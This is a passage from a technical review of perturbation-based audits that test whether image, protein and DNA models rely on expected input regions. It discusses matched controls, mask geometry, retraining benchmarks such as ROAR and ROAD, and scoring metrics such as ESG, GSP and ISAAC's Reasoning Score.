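Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a benchmark for comparing heat-map methods. A method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, the researchers replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, and they train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The further the new network's accuracy falls, the better the method did at finding informative pixels. Because the new network is trained on images that contain the filler colour, altered test images now resemble its training data.

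An auditor could do the same with a prior region, for instance by masking every binding pocket in the Davis data and training a new drug-target model. The new model's accuracy would show whether the rest of the input is enough to predict the label, but not whether the audited model relies on the region, because the audited model isn't used in the calculation. In the invented horse example, model A uses the horse and model B uses the photographer's tag. A new network trained with the horse covered in every picture can learn the tag, and one trained with the tag covered can learn the horse. Accuracy stays high in both cases, whether the auditor began with model A or model B.

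Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one, and one of their tests shows how much this can matter. They generated data with 16 features that all contained a shared source of noise, but only four carried information about the label. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy held until those 12 were gone if the model was retrained, but fell quickly if it was not. They took this as evidence that retraining is necessary.

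That is the right conclusion if the aim is to find informative features. But a linear model fitted to such data will generally give weight to the 12 uninformative features, because they let it estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. The original model relied on them, which probably explains the fast drop. An audit of reliance should report that drop, but retraining hides it.

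Retraining is still a useful check on the data. If a model trained without pockets predicts binding as well as one trained with them, the dataset allows a shortcut, and models trained on it are worth auditing.

### How the outline of a region can reveal the answer

Retraining introduces another problem, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with a simple task. A classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. The researcher blacks out the object in every picture and trains a new classifier on the altered pictures. The new classifier can still score perfectly, because the black patch is where the object was.

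Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (which pixels are missing) and $x'$ the picture after filling. Writing $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one variable tells about another, they derive

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask. The third is the information about the class that the mask adds beyond the filled picture.

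In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the remaining pixels carry no information about the class and the mask carries one bit. If the filler is black, the mask is plainly visible, so the third term is zero and the classifier receives the whole bit. If the filler blends in perfectly, nobody can tell where the mask was, so the third term is one bit. It cancels the second term, and the classifier can only guess.

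This led Rong and colleagues to develop ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, making the mask harder to detect. They found that skipping retraining with this filler didn't change the results much and saved up to 99% of the computation. They also reported that ROAD ranked heat-map methods more consistently. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) later found that ROAD did no better than simple baselines across a wider range of models and datasets.

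The shape of a mask also affects how much information it destroys. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each photograph in a bird dataset and retrained the model. Accuracy was 0.71 when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 0.28 when they formed one rectangle. With 90% missing, accuracy fell to 0.62 for scattered pixels and 0.05 for a rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

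A heat-map method can improve its score just by producing blurrier maps. Song and colleagues smoothed the maps from several methods. Smoothing cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

A perturbation audit does not retrain the model, so the model cannot learn to associate masks with labels. But a mask's outline can still reveal an object whose shape the model already recognises. If an auditor blacks out a horse exactly along its edge, this leaves a black horse-shaped patch, and a classifier that recognises silhouettes may still predict "horse". Covering a rectangle around the horse hides the silhouette, but it also hides some of the background.

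### What the matched control cancels

The matched control deals with part of this problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that each response is the sum of an evidence effect $E$ and an artefact $A$ caused by the filler. The difference between the prior-region response and the control response is then

$$(E_P + A_P) - (E_C + A_C) = (E_P - E_C) + (A_P - A_C).$$

The artefact cancels out if it is equally large in both regions. Using the same operator on the same number of components makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. The kinases in the Davis data have similar residues at many pocket positions, whereas their surface loops vary much more. The training data therefore contain many different loops but hardly any kinases without the usual pocket residues. A masked pocket may be further from the training data than a masked loop, and the output may change more for that reason alone. In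 I-SAFE, Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge that their controls match the operator and the number of residues but not every local property of the sequence.

A large artefact can also hide a model's real reliance on a region. Jain and colleagues blacked out the top-ranked image patches under four rankings, one of them random, and ResNet-50's answers changed at about the same rate for all four. If covering almost anything changes the answer, covering the relevant region cannot change it much more, so even a model that relies on that region will fail the audit.

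An auditor can try to measure how strange the two disturbed inputs are. Qiu and colleagues give each disturbed image an "inlier score" between 0 and 1, based on how closely a network's internal features match those of the nearest class, and give strange images less weight. This score is not ideal for comparing a prior region with a control, because covering the object weakens the match with its class even when the filler looks natural. For proteins, a separate language model trained on natural sequences could estimate how improbable each disturbed sequence is. If the sequence with the pocket masked is much less probable than the one with the control masked, the auditor should distrust the difference in responses.

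### A procedure for choosing

No way of filling in a region is neutral for every model, so the auditor needs several methods whose errors are unlikely to coincide. These are best chosen before seeing any of the model's responses, because afterwards it is easy to keep only the method that gives the expected answer.

1. **Use at least two operators of different kinds.** Black and grey patches are too similar, because both leave a visible outline. Masking and same-class substitution make a better pair for proteins, and masking and inpainting for images. If both give a larger response in the prior region, the artefact of one operator is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In ISAAC the three models kept the same order under masking and substitution, though their scores differed. If a pocket matters under masking but not under same-class substitution, the model may be using only the general chemical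 type of each residue, or it may be reacting to the X's. Substituting residues from a different class can help to separate these explanations.

2. **Use several strengths.** The auditor can vary the share of pocket residues, the radius of a blur or the guidance scale of an edit, and apply the same strengths to the control. A response that jumps at the weakest setting and then stays flat, in both regions, suggests an artefact. The response need not grow steadily, however. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a classifier that estimates age: as a young person's hair turns from brown to grey the estimate may rise, but it may fall again at pure white, a colour that some young people choose. A test with only brown and white hair would miss this.

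3. **Run the same disturbance where the region should not matter.** For a drug known to bind far from the ATP pocket, masking that pocket should have little effect on the score. In a healthy patient's X-ray, inpainting a patch of lung should not make the model report disease. A strong response in such cases gives a rough estimate of the artefact. For tabular data, Hameed and colleagues add four columns of random numbers before training, which cannot contain real evidence. They also train a model on shuffled labels, and if the real model's accuracy on disturbed inputs falls below that model's, they suspect that the inputs have become unrealistic.

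Someone also has to inspect inpainted and edited images, since an editing model may leave part of the evidence in place or alter something else. For medical images, this requires a physician. Testing with an editing tool that wasn't used to develop the audit is a further check.

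## Building the matched control

The matched control shows how much a model's output would have changed if the same disturbance had landed somewhere else.

### A drop with nothing to compare it to

A study of DNA shows what can go wrong without a control. When a cell makes an RNA molecule, it cuts the end and adds a tail of A's, a step called polyadenylation. The cut usually falls 10 to 30 letters after a short signal, most often AATAAA or ATTAAA. In *PolyA-GLM*, Saha, Fahmi and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise 101-letter stretches of DNA with a cut site in the middle. They then replaced AATAAA and ATTAAA in true sites with random letters of equal length and counted how many sites one model missed. They concluded that the experiments confirmed the models' ability to detect the signal. Their methods section describes no equivalent replacement at other positions.

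A drop in the model's score could have at least three explanations. The model may use the motif. It may instead respond to any six random letters, wherever they are placed. Or it may respond to the change in base composition, since AATAAA contains no G or C, while six random letters contain three on average. A model that had learned only that cut sites lie in stretches rich in A and T would therefore also give a lower score.

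The training data make the first explanation less obvious. Saha and colleagues chose negative examples that also contained one of the two motifs at the right distance, so that the model would have to learn from the surrounding sequence. Only true sites can therefore lack both motifs, and a model that used the motif alone would not be expected to lower its score when the motif was removed. If the score does fall, the model must be combining the motif with the surrounding sequence or responding to something else about the replacement.

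Saha and colleagues also varied the share of motifs they replaced, from 10% to 100%. This looks like a test at several strengths, but each motif is either intact or completely replaced. If every sequence has one motif and a share $p$ of them is replaced, the expected number of missed sites is

$$N(p) = (1-p)\,N(0) + p\,N(1).$$

This is a straight line between the two ends regardless of what causes the errors, so the intermediate steps add no evidence that the model uses the motif.

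Replacing six letters elsewhere in the same 101-letter stretch would test the second explanation. To test the third, the auditor could choose a control stretch that also consists of A's and T's but is not a signal. The auditor could instead shuffle the motif's own letters, which preserves its composition, but shuffling so short a motif can produce another signal. AATAAA has only six arrangements, including the original and AAAATA, which Saha and colleagues list among 18 known variants of the signal. Two rearrangements of ATTAAA are on the same list. The auditor has to exclude these and then shuffle a control stretch of the same composition.

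The correction can be large. On one task in *When Evidence Vanishes*, covering the surgical instruments in an image lowered a model's accuracy by 39 points, but a random mask of the same area lowered it by 23.

### What the auditor can match

In I-SAFE, Tarantino and colleagues define a matched perturbation pair on an audit set $\mathcal{A}$. Two perturbations form such a pair if there is one operator $\Phi$ such that, for every input $x$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

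$$\varphi^{\text{mech}}(x) = \Phi\bigl(x, \mathcal{P}(x)\bigr), \qquad \varphi^{\text{spur}}(x) = \Phi\bigl(x, S^{\text{spur}}(x)\bigr),$$

$$S^{\text{spur}}(x) \subseteq [M] \setminus \mathcal{P}(x), \qquad |S^{\text{spur}}(x)| = |\mathcal{P}(x)|.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the prior region and $S^{\text{spur}}(x)$ is the control region.

The definition fixes the operator and the number of parts, and requires the control to lie outside the prior region. Many control regions satisfy it, and they may differ from the prior region in other ways that affect the output.

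| Property to match | What a match rules out | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One filler looks stranger than the other | Black over a tumour, blur over healthy tissue |
| Number of parts | More damage causes more change | 85 pocket residues against 20 others |
| Magnitude | The operator altered one region more | Blurring a face against blurring clear sky |
| Shape | The model reacts to the outline | A horse-shaped patch against a square |
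| Contiguity | Scattered damage reaches more of the model's calculations | 20 adjacent residues against 20 separate ones |
| Position | The model is more sensitive in some places | The centre of an image against a corner |
| Local composition | The model reacts to losing a type of content | A run of A's and T's against a mixed stretch |

Perturbing the same number of residues in two regions can still change them by different amounts. Suppose the operator replaces each residue with a random member of its chemical class, and the draw can return the original. A residue then stays the same half the time if its class has two members, and a fifth of the time if its class has five. If the pocket and the control contain different mixtures of residues, the operator will change more of them in one region than in the other. An auditor can check this by counting the residues that changed in each region.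 For images, the auditor can compare the average change in pixel value.

This measurement has to come from the input. If the auditor chose controls that changed the model's internal features as much as the prior-region perturbation did, that would remove the difference the audit is meant to find.

### The shape of the controls in ISAAC

Tarantino and colleagues drew ISAAC's control residues uniformly at random from outside the pocket, and they report how the two kinds of scope differ in shape:

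| Scope | Contiguity | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the pocket | 0.922 | 227 |
| Outside the pocket | 0.195 | 754 |

Contiguity is the share of selected residues that are next to another selected residue in the sequence. Spread is the average distance, in sequence positions, between the first and last selected residues. So the pocket perturbations mostly alter runs of adjacent residues in one part of the protein, while the controls alter isolated residues along most of its length.

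Uniform sampling alone produces nearly this pattern. If it selects each residue with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of a residue's two neighbours is also selected is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, close to the reported value.

The difference could matter for convolutional models, which include DeepDTA and DeepConvDTI, two of the three models that ISAAC audits. A convolution slides a short window along the sequence and computes a value at each position from the letters inside the window. With a window of width $w$, and away from the ends of the sequence, $k$ adjacent changed residues touch $k + w - 1$ windows. If the same number of residues are at least $w$ positions apart, they touch $kw$ windows. For 20 residues and a window of width 8, this gives

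$$20 + 8 - 1 = 27 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 20 \times 8 = 160.$$

Scattered changes reach about six times as many windows as adjacent ones, but they alter each window less. Each changed residue falls in eight windows either way, so the 160 overlaps cover 160 windows with one change each when the changes are scattered, and 27 windows with about six each when they are adjacent. The arrangement makes a difference on average only when the effects of the changes don't simply add up. For example, if a filter responds only to an exact eight-residue pattern, one changed residue is enough to stop the response. Scattered changes could then stop it at 160 positions, and adjacent ones at only 27.

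ISAAC's scopes are less extreme than this. In an invented protein of 800 residues, with an 85-residue pocket made up of 15 separate runs, masking the pocket touches at most $85 + 15 \times 7 = 190$ of the 793 windows. Masking 85 random residues outside the pocket touches roughly 460, more than twice as many.

This may help explain why the two convolutional models responded more strongly to the controls than to the pocket, but nobody has established that it does. Tarantino and colleagues point out that the third model, TAPB, showed the opposite pattern on average, so the mismatch does not shift every model's response in the same direction. They add that this does not rule out an effect of locality. TAPB has a different architecture, with an attention mechanism designed around the target protein, and may be less sensitive to scattered changes. The results are consistent with a real difference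 in reliance on the pocket, an effect of geometry, or both.

An auditor could separate these explanations with a control of the same shape. The simplest method is to shift the whole pattern of pocket positions along the sequence. If a pocket spans positions 300 to 527, subtracting 250 from every position gives a control from 50 to 277 with the same runs and gaps. This works only if the protein has enough room on one side of the pocket. In a shorter protein, the auditor can move each run separately, which preserves the run lengths but not the overall spread.

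The auditor can also measure the effect of geometry without touching the pocket, by perturbing two equal-sized sets of residues outside it, one in contiguous runs and one scattered. If the model's output changes about equally for both, geometry is unlikely to explain the difference between the pocket and the controls. If the scattered set has a much stronger effect, the original comparison needs to be repeated with better controls.

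The control also differs from the pocket in location. A kinase domain has roughly 250 to 300 residues, so a control with an average spread of 754 must extend well beyond it. A model might respond differently to the pocket and the control because it treats the kinase domain differently from the rest of the protein, without relying on the pocket in particular. Taking the control from the non-pocket part of the kinase domain would test this.

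Those residues, however, are more likely to influence binding, for instance by holding the pocket in shape. The more closely a control resembles the prior region, the more likely it is to contain evidence too. It therefore helps to use one control inside the kinase domain and another far from it. If the pocket produces a larger response than both controls, the choice of control matters little. If it produces a larger response than only the distant control, the model may be using the domain as a whole, or the nearby residues may carry real evidence.

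### Moving the mask within an image

Shape is easier to preserve in images, because the auditor can move the mask. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tests models that answer questions such as "Is there a polyp?" about a medical image. He enlarges an expert's outline of the lesion by 5 pixels and fills in the area with an inpainting tool. For the control, he moves the same enlarged outline to a random place on other tissue in the same image and fills it in with the same tool. The control must not overlap the enlarged lesion outline, so the lesion stays unchanged.

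Even with the same tool and shape, the two edits may leave different traces, because one replaces a lesion and the other replaces healthy tissue. If a simple classifier can easily tell the edits apart by texture, the audited model may be able to as well. Gurram checks for this with such a classifier and filters the images until its AUROC is at most 0.60. On the main test set, it is 0.56. Other auditors could use the same check.

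A random location can still be a poor match. The centre of a chest X-ray shows the heart and lungs, while a corner may show little more than a shoulder or empty background. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares two positions for a blacked-out control rectangle the same size as the radiologist's box. One is in the corner furthest from the box, and the other is in an anatomically matched position, normally the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest.

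When the mirrored rectangle overlaps the original box, as it can when the finding is near the midline, Lotfinia and colleagues move it up or down on the same side to the nearest free position, or sideways if there is none. Of their 452 cases, 322 have a mirrored control and 119 have a shifted one. In the other 11, the box is too large for either, so the control goes in the corner, where it still overlaps the box. These 11 are not matched pairs under I-SAFE's definition, and an auditor could leave them out without losing much data.

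The mirrored control changed more answers than the corner control did in the systems that used the image. This could mean that the corner was too easy a comparison, because covering it removes so little. It could also mean that the mirrored mask removed real evidence, which Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge for findings that affect both sides of the chest, such as fluid in both lungs. Using mirrored controls only for one-sided findings would avoid most of this problem. So would reporting results separately for each type of placement, which they do.

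A model could have learned to respond to edits at a particular location, and a control that masks distant tissue would not reveal this. For example, if every erased lesion in the training images was labeled "absent", the model might learn to predict "absent" whenever the place where a lesion would normally be has been edited, even if the lesion is still there.

Gurram's solution is to edit a ring around the lesion. The ring starts 2 pixels outside the lesion's edge and has a matched area, and the lesion itself stays intact. For a round lesion of radius $r$, a ring of the same area has an outer radius of

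$$R = \sqrt{(r+2)^2 + r^2}.$$

With a radius of 20 pixels, the ring is just under 8 pixels wide. If the model predicts no lesion as often after this edit as after the lesion is removed, it is responding to the edit or its location, not to the missing lesion.

The ring matches the lesion's location but not its shape. It may also cover real evidence, since disease often affects the tissue around a lesion, and a model may need the contrast with that tissue to detect the lesion. A second view from the same study avoids some of these problems. Gurram erases the lesion and its 5-pixel margin, then restores the lesion's original pixels. Only the margin remains edited, so the model's answer should return to what it was before the erasure.

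### Swapping the whole image

Many datasets have a label for each image but no outline of the evidence. For these datasets, Lotfinia and colleagues also describe a control in which they keep the question the same and replace the X-ray with one from a different patient. The correct answer about the finding stays the same in a same-label swap and changes in an opposite-label swap.

The same-label swap is the control. It changes the patient and nearly everything else in the image but keeps the correct answer the same, while the opposite-label swap also changes the correct answer. A model that uses the relevant content should change its answer more often after the opposite-label swap. If it changes its answer equally often after both, it is responding to differences between the images that are unrelated to the label. If it never changes its answer, it may be relying on the question alone.

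Neither swap needs an artificial filler, so both avoid grey patches and inpainting errors. But the two new images can differ in more than the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues match them on the label only, so the view, the other diseases and any medical devices may all vary. If patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, for example, a model that detects the tube will follow the label without using the lung region. Lotfinia and colleagues controlled for view by repeating the analysis on the 680 of 1,852 questions in which both new images had the same view as the original.

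Gurram objects that a swap changes everything about the image, so the model's answer may change because of the image's general appearance. This is a fair criticism of swaps as a test of reliance on a lesion, because they can show that a model uses image content that goes with the label, but not where that content is. It makes sense to run the swaps first, since they take little effort, and to build regional controls only for models whose answers change.

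The same design would work for drug-target models. The auditor keeps the drug and replaces the kinase, first with another that binds the drug and then with one that does not. Here too, the kinases should be absent from the model's training data, so that the model cannot rely on memorised binding records.

### When two regions carry the same evidence

All the controls so far disturb one region at a time, so they can miss a cue the model uses. Suppose a model detects two cues, one inside the prior region with strength $a$ and one outside it with strength $b$, and outputs the larger strength. Both strengths are 0.9, and removing a cue sets its strength to 0. If the auditor removes only one cue, the other keeps the output at 0.9. The output changes only when the auditor removes both.

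The table compares this model with three others that give the same output on the intact input.

| Model output | Intact | Inside cue removed | Outside cue removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of $a$ and $b$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Smaller of $a$ and $b$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who removes only the inside cue cannot distinguish a model that ignores it from one that has a backup. Removing the outside cue as well separates all four models. If $x_P$, $x_C$ and $x_{PC}$ are the inputs with the inside cue, the outside cue and both cues removed, the quantity

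$$I = f(x) - f(x_P) - f(x_C) + f(x_{PC})$$

shows how the cues combine. It is zero when their effects add up, as in the first two rows. For the model that takes the larger value it is $-0.9$, a sign of redundancy, and for the model that takes the smaller value it is $+0.9$, because that model needs both cues.

Real data often contain redundant evidence. In the X-rays that Lotfinia and colleagues used, 88 image-finding pairs had two or more boxes. Their mask covered one box at a time and left the others visible, so a model could still find the disease. They suggest masking all of a finding's boxes together. Evidence may also lie outside all the boxes. Radiologists in the same study kept most of their correct answers when they read the masked images, but this does not show that they had ignored the marked region.

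A joint perturbation covers more of the input than a single one, so it needs a larger control. If the auditor masks the pocket and a second region of 30 residues, the control should mask the same total number of residues elsewhere, in pieces of the same sizes. Otherwise the extra damage alone could explain the larger response.

The auditor often doesn't know where the backup cue is. Testing every pair of regions takes many runs, because a protein of 600 residues, divided into blocks of 30, has 190 pairs of blocks. Keeping the pocket masked and masking each of the other blocks in turn takes at most 20 runs per input. If a block has little effect on its own but a large one once the pocket is masked, it probably contains a backup. This search misses cases with two backups, since masking one still leaves the other.

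To cover those cases, the auditor leaves the prior region intact, disturbs everything else, and checks whether the prediction holds. If it does, the prior region is enough for the model to reach its answer, even if the model could also have reached it another way. In the table, this test corresponds to removing the outside cue. The models that output $a$ or the larger value still score 0.9, while the one that depends only on $b$ falls to 0.

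This test also needs a control, because a model may give an almost empty input a high score regardless of which region is kept. The auditor should repeat the test, keeping only a region of the same size and shape as the pocket from elsewhere in the input. If the score is just as high, it is not specific to the pocket.

A low score is harder to interpret. Keeping only an 85-residue pocket in a 600-residue protein means masking 515 residues, or 86% of the sequence, and the model was probably never trained on anything like that. The prediction may fail even if the model relies only on the pocket. Masking the surroundings in steps, for example 20%, 40% and 60% of them, is more informative. If the score stays higher with the pocket intact than with a region of the same size elsewhere intact, at the same level of masking, the pocket is contributing to the prediction, even if the score is close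 to zero when only the pocket is left.

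## Scoring the difference between the two responses

The published scores for comparing an audit's two responses measure different things, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Plain differences

The simplest score subtracts one response from the other. When a model answers yes or no, its response is whether the answer changed. In their chest X-ray audit, Lotfinia and colleagues take the images on which a model correctly reports a finding. The causal grounding rate (CGR) is the share of these answers that change when a black rectangle covers the radiologist's box. Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) is the share that stay the same when the rectangle lies elsewhere. The grounding specificity premium is the difference between the two rates of change:

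$$\text{GSP} = \text{CGR} - (1 - \text{IS}).$$

If covering the box changes 30% of the answers and covering another area changes 10%, GSP is 20 percentage points. A model scores 0 if it never changes its answer or if it changes it equally often wherever the rectangle is placed. Any weakness in the control also affects the score. In the systems that used the image, GSP was 1.9 to 9.7 points lower with the anatomically matched control than with the corner control.

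They score their image swaps in the same way. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share of correct answers that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label, and the unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label. The difference is

$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (1 - \text{UAR}).$$

For yes-or-no questions, the swap specificity premium (SSP) equals the model's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, measured on the new images. Sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that the model calls positive, and specificity is the share of images without it that the model calls negative. The equality holds because a changed answer is correct for an opposite-label image, an unchanged answer is correct for a same-label image, and each case contributes one new image with the finding and one without. A model that always answers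 yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its SSP is 0.

Gurram uses the same form for erased lesions. His models can report a finding, call it absent or refer the case to a doctor. If $E$ is the image with the lesion erased and $C$ is the image with an edit of the same shape elsewhere, the Evidence Sensitivity Gap is

$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{absent or refer} \mid E) - P(\text{absent or refer} \mid C).$$

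GSP and ESG treat a model's original mistakes differently. Suppose a model misses 20% of lesions in the intact images but responds perfectly to the other 80%. It answers no whenever the lesion is erased, but it also answers no for the 20% it missed when they appear in the control images, so its ESG is 0.8. A score that starts from correct answers, as GSP does, would be 1. ESG combines how well a model detects lesions with how much it relies on them. GSP isolates reliance but uses different cases for each model, and there may be too few of them for a useful estimate, as with one system that Lotfinia and colleagues audited, which answered yes on only 25 of 452 images. They also compared CGR and IS on the 290 cases that every image-using system answered correctly, so that these systems were scored on the same cases.

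All three scores count only changes of answer. If covering a lesion lowers a model's probability for "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer is still "yes" and the scores don't reflect the drop. When the auditor has access to the probabilities, subtracting one from the other loses less information.

### A ceiling on what a decision rule can add

Developers sometimes leave a model as it is and change only how its output becomes an answer, for instance by referring every uncertain case to a doctor. Gurram proves that such a rule cannot raise ESG above a fixed limit. Let $S$ be whatever signals the rule receives, such as the model's probabilities or the answers of several models. Then any rule based on $S$ alone satisfies

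$$\text{ESG} \le \mathrm{TV}\bigl(P(S \mid E),\, P(S \mid C)\bigr).$$

The right side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Gurram derives the bound from a general theorem, the data-processing inequality. For a signal with finitely many values, a few steps are enough. Let $g(s)$ be the probability that the rule denies or refers when the signal is $s$. Then

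$$\text{ESG} = \sum_s g(s)\,\bigl[P(s \mid E) - P(s \mid C)\bigr].$$

Since $g(s)$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when $g(s) = 1$ wherever the bracket is positive and $g(s) = 0$ wherever it is negative. This maximum is the sum of the positive brackets, which is the total variation distance.

An invented model shows what the limit means in practice. Its signal is a crude confidence level that the lesion is present.

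| Signal | Lesion erased | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Only the low signal is more likely after an erasure, so the ceiling is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$. A rule that reports no lesion when the signal is low reaches this ceiling. If the developer extends the rule to medium signals, ESG stays at $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. The model then reports only 20% of erased lesions instead of 50%, which looks like a large improvement by itself, but it also misses 40% of the lesions that are still there, up from 10%.

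Gurram saw the same pattern with rules that combined several signals. On images edited with a tool that was not used in training, the rules raised a measure of clinical usefulness from 0.444 to as much as 0.686 by denying or referring more often. But ESG stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.600 for the model alone.

ESG still depends on the decision rule despite the bound, because a poor rule can score far below it. In the invented example, a model that never denies anything scores 0 even though its signals are the same. Gurram therefore also reports the AUROC for telling erased images from control images, which uses the whole range of signals and has no threshold. In the example, the AUROC is 0.76 under every rule.

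He also estimated the ceiling for a rule that can use the model's internal activations. He trained a linear classifier on them to distinguish images with the lesion erased from images with a ring edited around it. The classifier's detection rate for erased images minus its false alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation distance, so it gives a lower bound on the ceiling. For a model without Gurram's training, this bound was at least 0.55 with one editing tool, but the gap in the model's own answers was 0.02. A low ESG can therefore occur even when the model's activations contain information about the missing lesion, if the model doesn't use that information in its answer.

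### Accuracy under noise and the largest possible gap

Some scores use accuracy instead of changes in the model's answer. Singla and colleagues define "core accuracy" as a model's accuracy when noise covers everything outside the core region. They found that ImageNet models with the same accuracy on clean images could have very different core accuracies. But the score has no control, so a low value may only mean that noise anywhere in the image disrupts the model.

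Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, supply the missing comparison. They add random noise either to the object or to the background of about 5,000 test pictures in ten classes. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise in the foreground, $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background and $\bar a$ is the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

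$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 0.8 with background noise and 0.6 with foreground noise. The average is 0.7, so

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{2 \times 0.3} = 0.33.$$

The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with this average can have. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so with an average of 0.7 the most extreme pair is 1.0 and 0.4, a gap of 0.6. The model's gap is a third of that. Dividing by the largest possible gap adjusts for the fact that a model that resists noise well, or one that fails under any noise, can only have a small gap. RFS runs from −1, when only background noise does damage, to 1, when only foreground noise does.

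The correction becomes unstable near the ends of the scale. If very weak noise on the object causes one error in 5,000 pictures and weak noise on the background causes none, the observed gap equals the largest possible gap, and RFS is 1. A model that noise hardly affects can get the maximum score because of a single picture. Moayeri and colleagues use seven noise levels, which makes a single picture less likely to decide the result, but an auditor should still report the two accuracies next to RFS.

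The object and background regions that RFS compares also usually differ in size, so noise of the same strength per pixel adds more total noise to the larger region. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal total noise in both regions and got similar results.

For single pictures, the score uses the probability that the model gives to the correct class instead of accuracy. This version identifies pictures where background noise lowers that probability more than foreground noise does, even when the model's overall score is positive.

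### ISAAC's Reasoning Score

Accuracies and shares of changed answers have the same scale for every model, but the raw outputs of drug-target models do not. If one model's scores run from −10 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, plain differences will be larger for the first even if both rely on the pocket equally. ISAAC uses division to remove this difference in scale.

For each drug-target pair $x$, Tarantino and colleagues perturb several random subsets of the pocket residues, each with its own matched control. This gives a collection of prior-region responses and a collection of control responses. Let $m_P(x)$ and $m_C(x)$ be the medians of the two collections. The Reasoning Score is

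$$\text{RS}(x) = \frac{|m_P(x)|}{|m_P(x)| + |m_C(x)|},$$

and the model's score is the average over the audit set. A value of 0.5 means that the two medians are equally large, and 0.6 means that the pocket's median is one and a half times the control's. If both medians are zero, Tarantino and colleagues set the score to 0.5, so a model that ignores the protein completely looks the same as one that responds strongly and equally everywhere.

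The division also discards the size of the response. Medians of 0.002 and 0.001 give the same score as medians of 2 and 1, and both count equally in the average. If a model hardly responds on the many Davis pairs that do not bind, ratios of very small numbers will make up most of its score. An auditor can check this by weighting each pair by its total response, or by leaving out pairs where both medians are close to zero.

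A more serious problem comes from the signs. The medians use signed responses, and ISAAC takes the absolute value only afterwards. Suppose three perturbations of a pocket change the output by −0.8, 0.8 and 0.05, and three controls change it by 0.1 each. The medians are 0.05 and 0.1, so

$$\text{RS} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.1} = 0.33.$$

The score suggests that the model responds more to the controls, although two of the three pocket perturbations moved the output eight times as far as any control did. Taking absolute values before computing the medians gives 0.8 for the pocket and 0.1 for the controls, and a score of 0.89.

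Tarantino and colleagues chose signed medians so that the score would be high only when perturbations of the pocket push the output in a consistent direction. They describe a low value caused by opposite signs as weak alignment, not low sensitivity. But a model that has learned the chemistry could well produce opposite signs, because masking one part of a pocket may remove a contact that holds the drug, while a substitution in another part may replace a bulky residue that was in the way. The version with absolute values is the better measure of reliance, which is how much the output depends on the region. Reporting both versions would show how much of a low score comes from cancellation.

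ISAAC's appendix adds three diagnostics that help a little:

- **Sign consistency** is the share of prior-region responses with the same sign as their median. Tarantino and colleagues treat 0.5 as the neutral value, but unless the median is zero, at least half of the responses must share its sign, so no model can fall below 0.5. The value expected from random signs depends on the number of perturbations: with three per input it is 0.75.
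- **The mechanistic-to-spurious ratio** is the average of $|m_P(x)|/|m_C(x)|$. It leans upwards. If the pocket's median is ten times the control's for one input and a tenth of it for another, the average ratio is 5.05, while the average Reasoning Score is 0.5.
- **Mechanistic dominance** is the share of inputs for which $|m_P(x)|$ is larger than $|m_C(x)|$. It treats a narrow win and a wide one alike, which protects it from extreme ratios.

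Two further scores pool the responses of all inputs. The separation coefficient is the distance between the pooled medians, divided by the interquartile range (IQR) of the prior-region responses, which is the width of their middle half:

$$C_{\text{sep}} = \frac{|\text{median}(\Delta_P) - \text{median}(\Delta_C)|}{\text{IQR}(\Delta_P)}.$$

Here $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_C$ are the pooled prior-region and control responses. The coefficient uses an absolute value, so it cannot show which region had the larger effect. For example, pocket and control medians of −0.5 and −0.1 give the same result as −0.1 and −0.5. The denominator also does not account for how widely the control responses vary.

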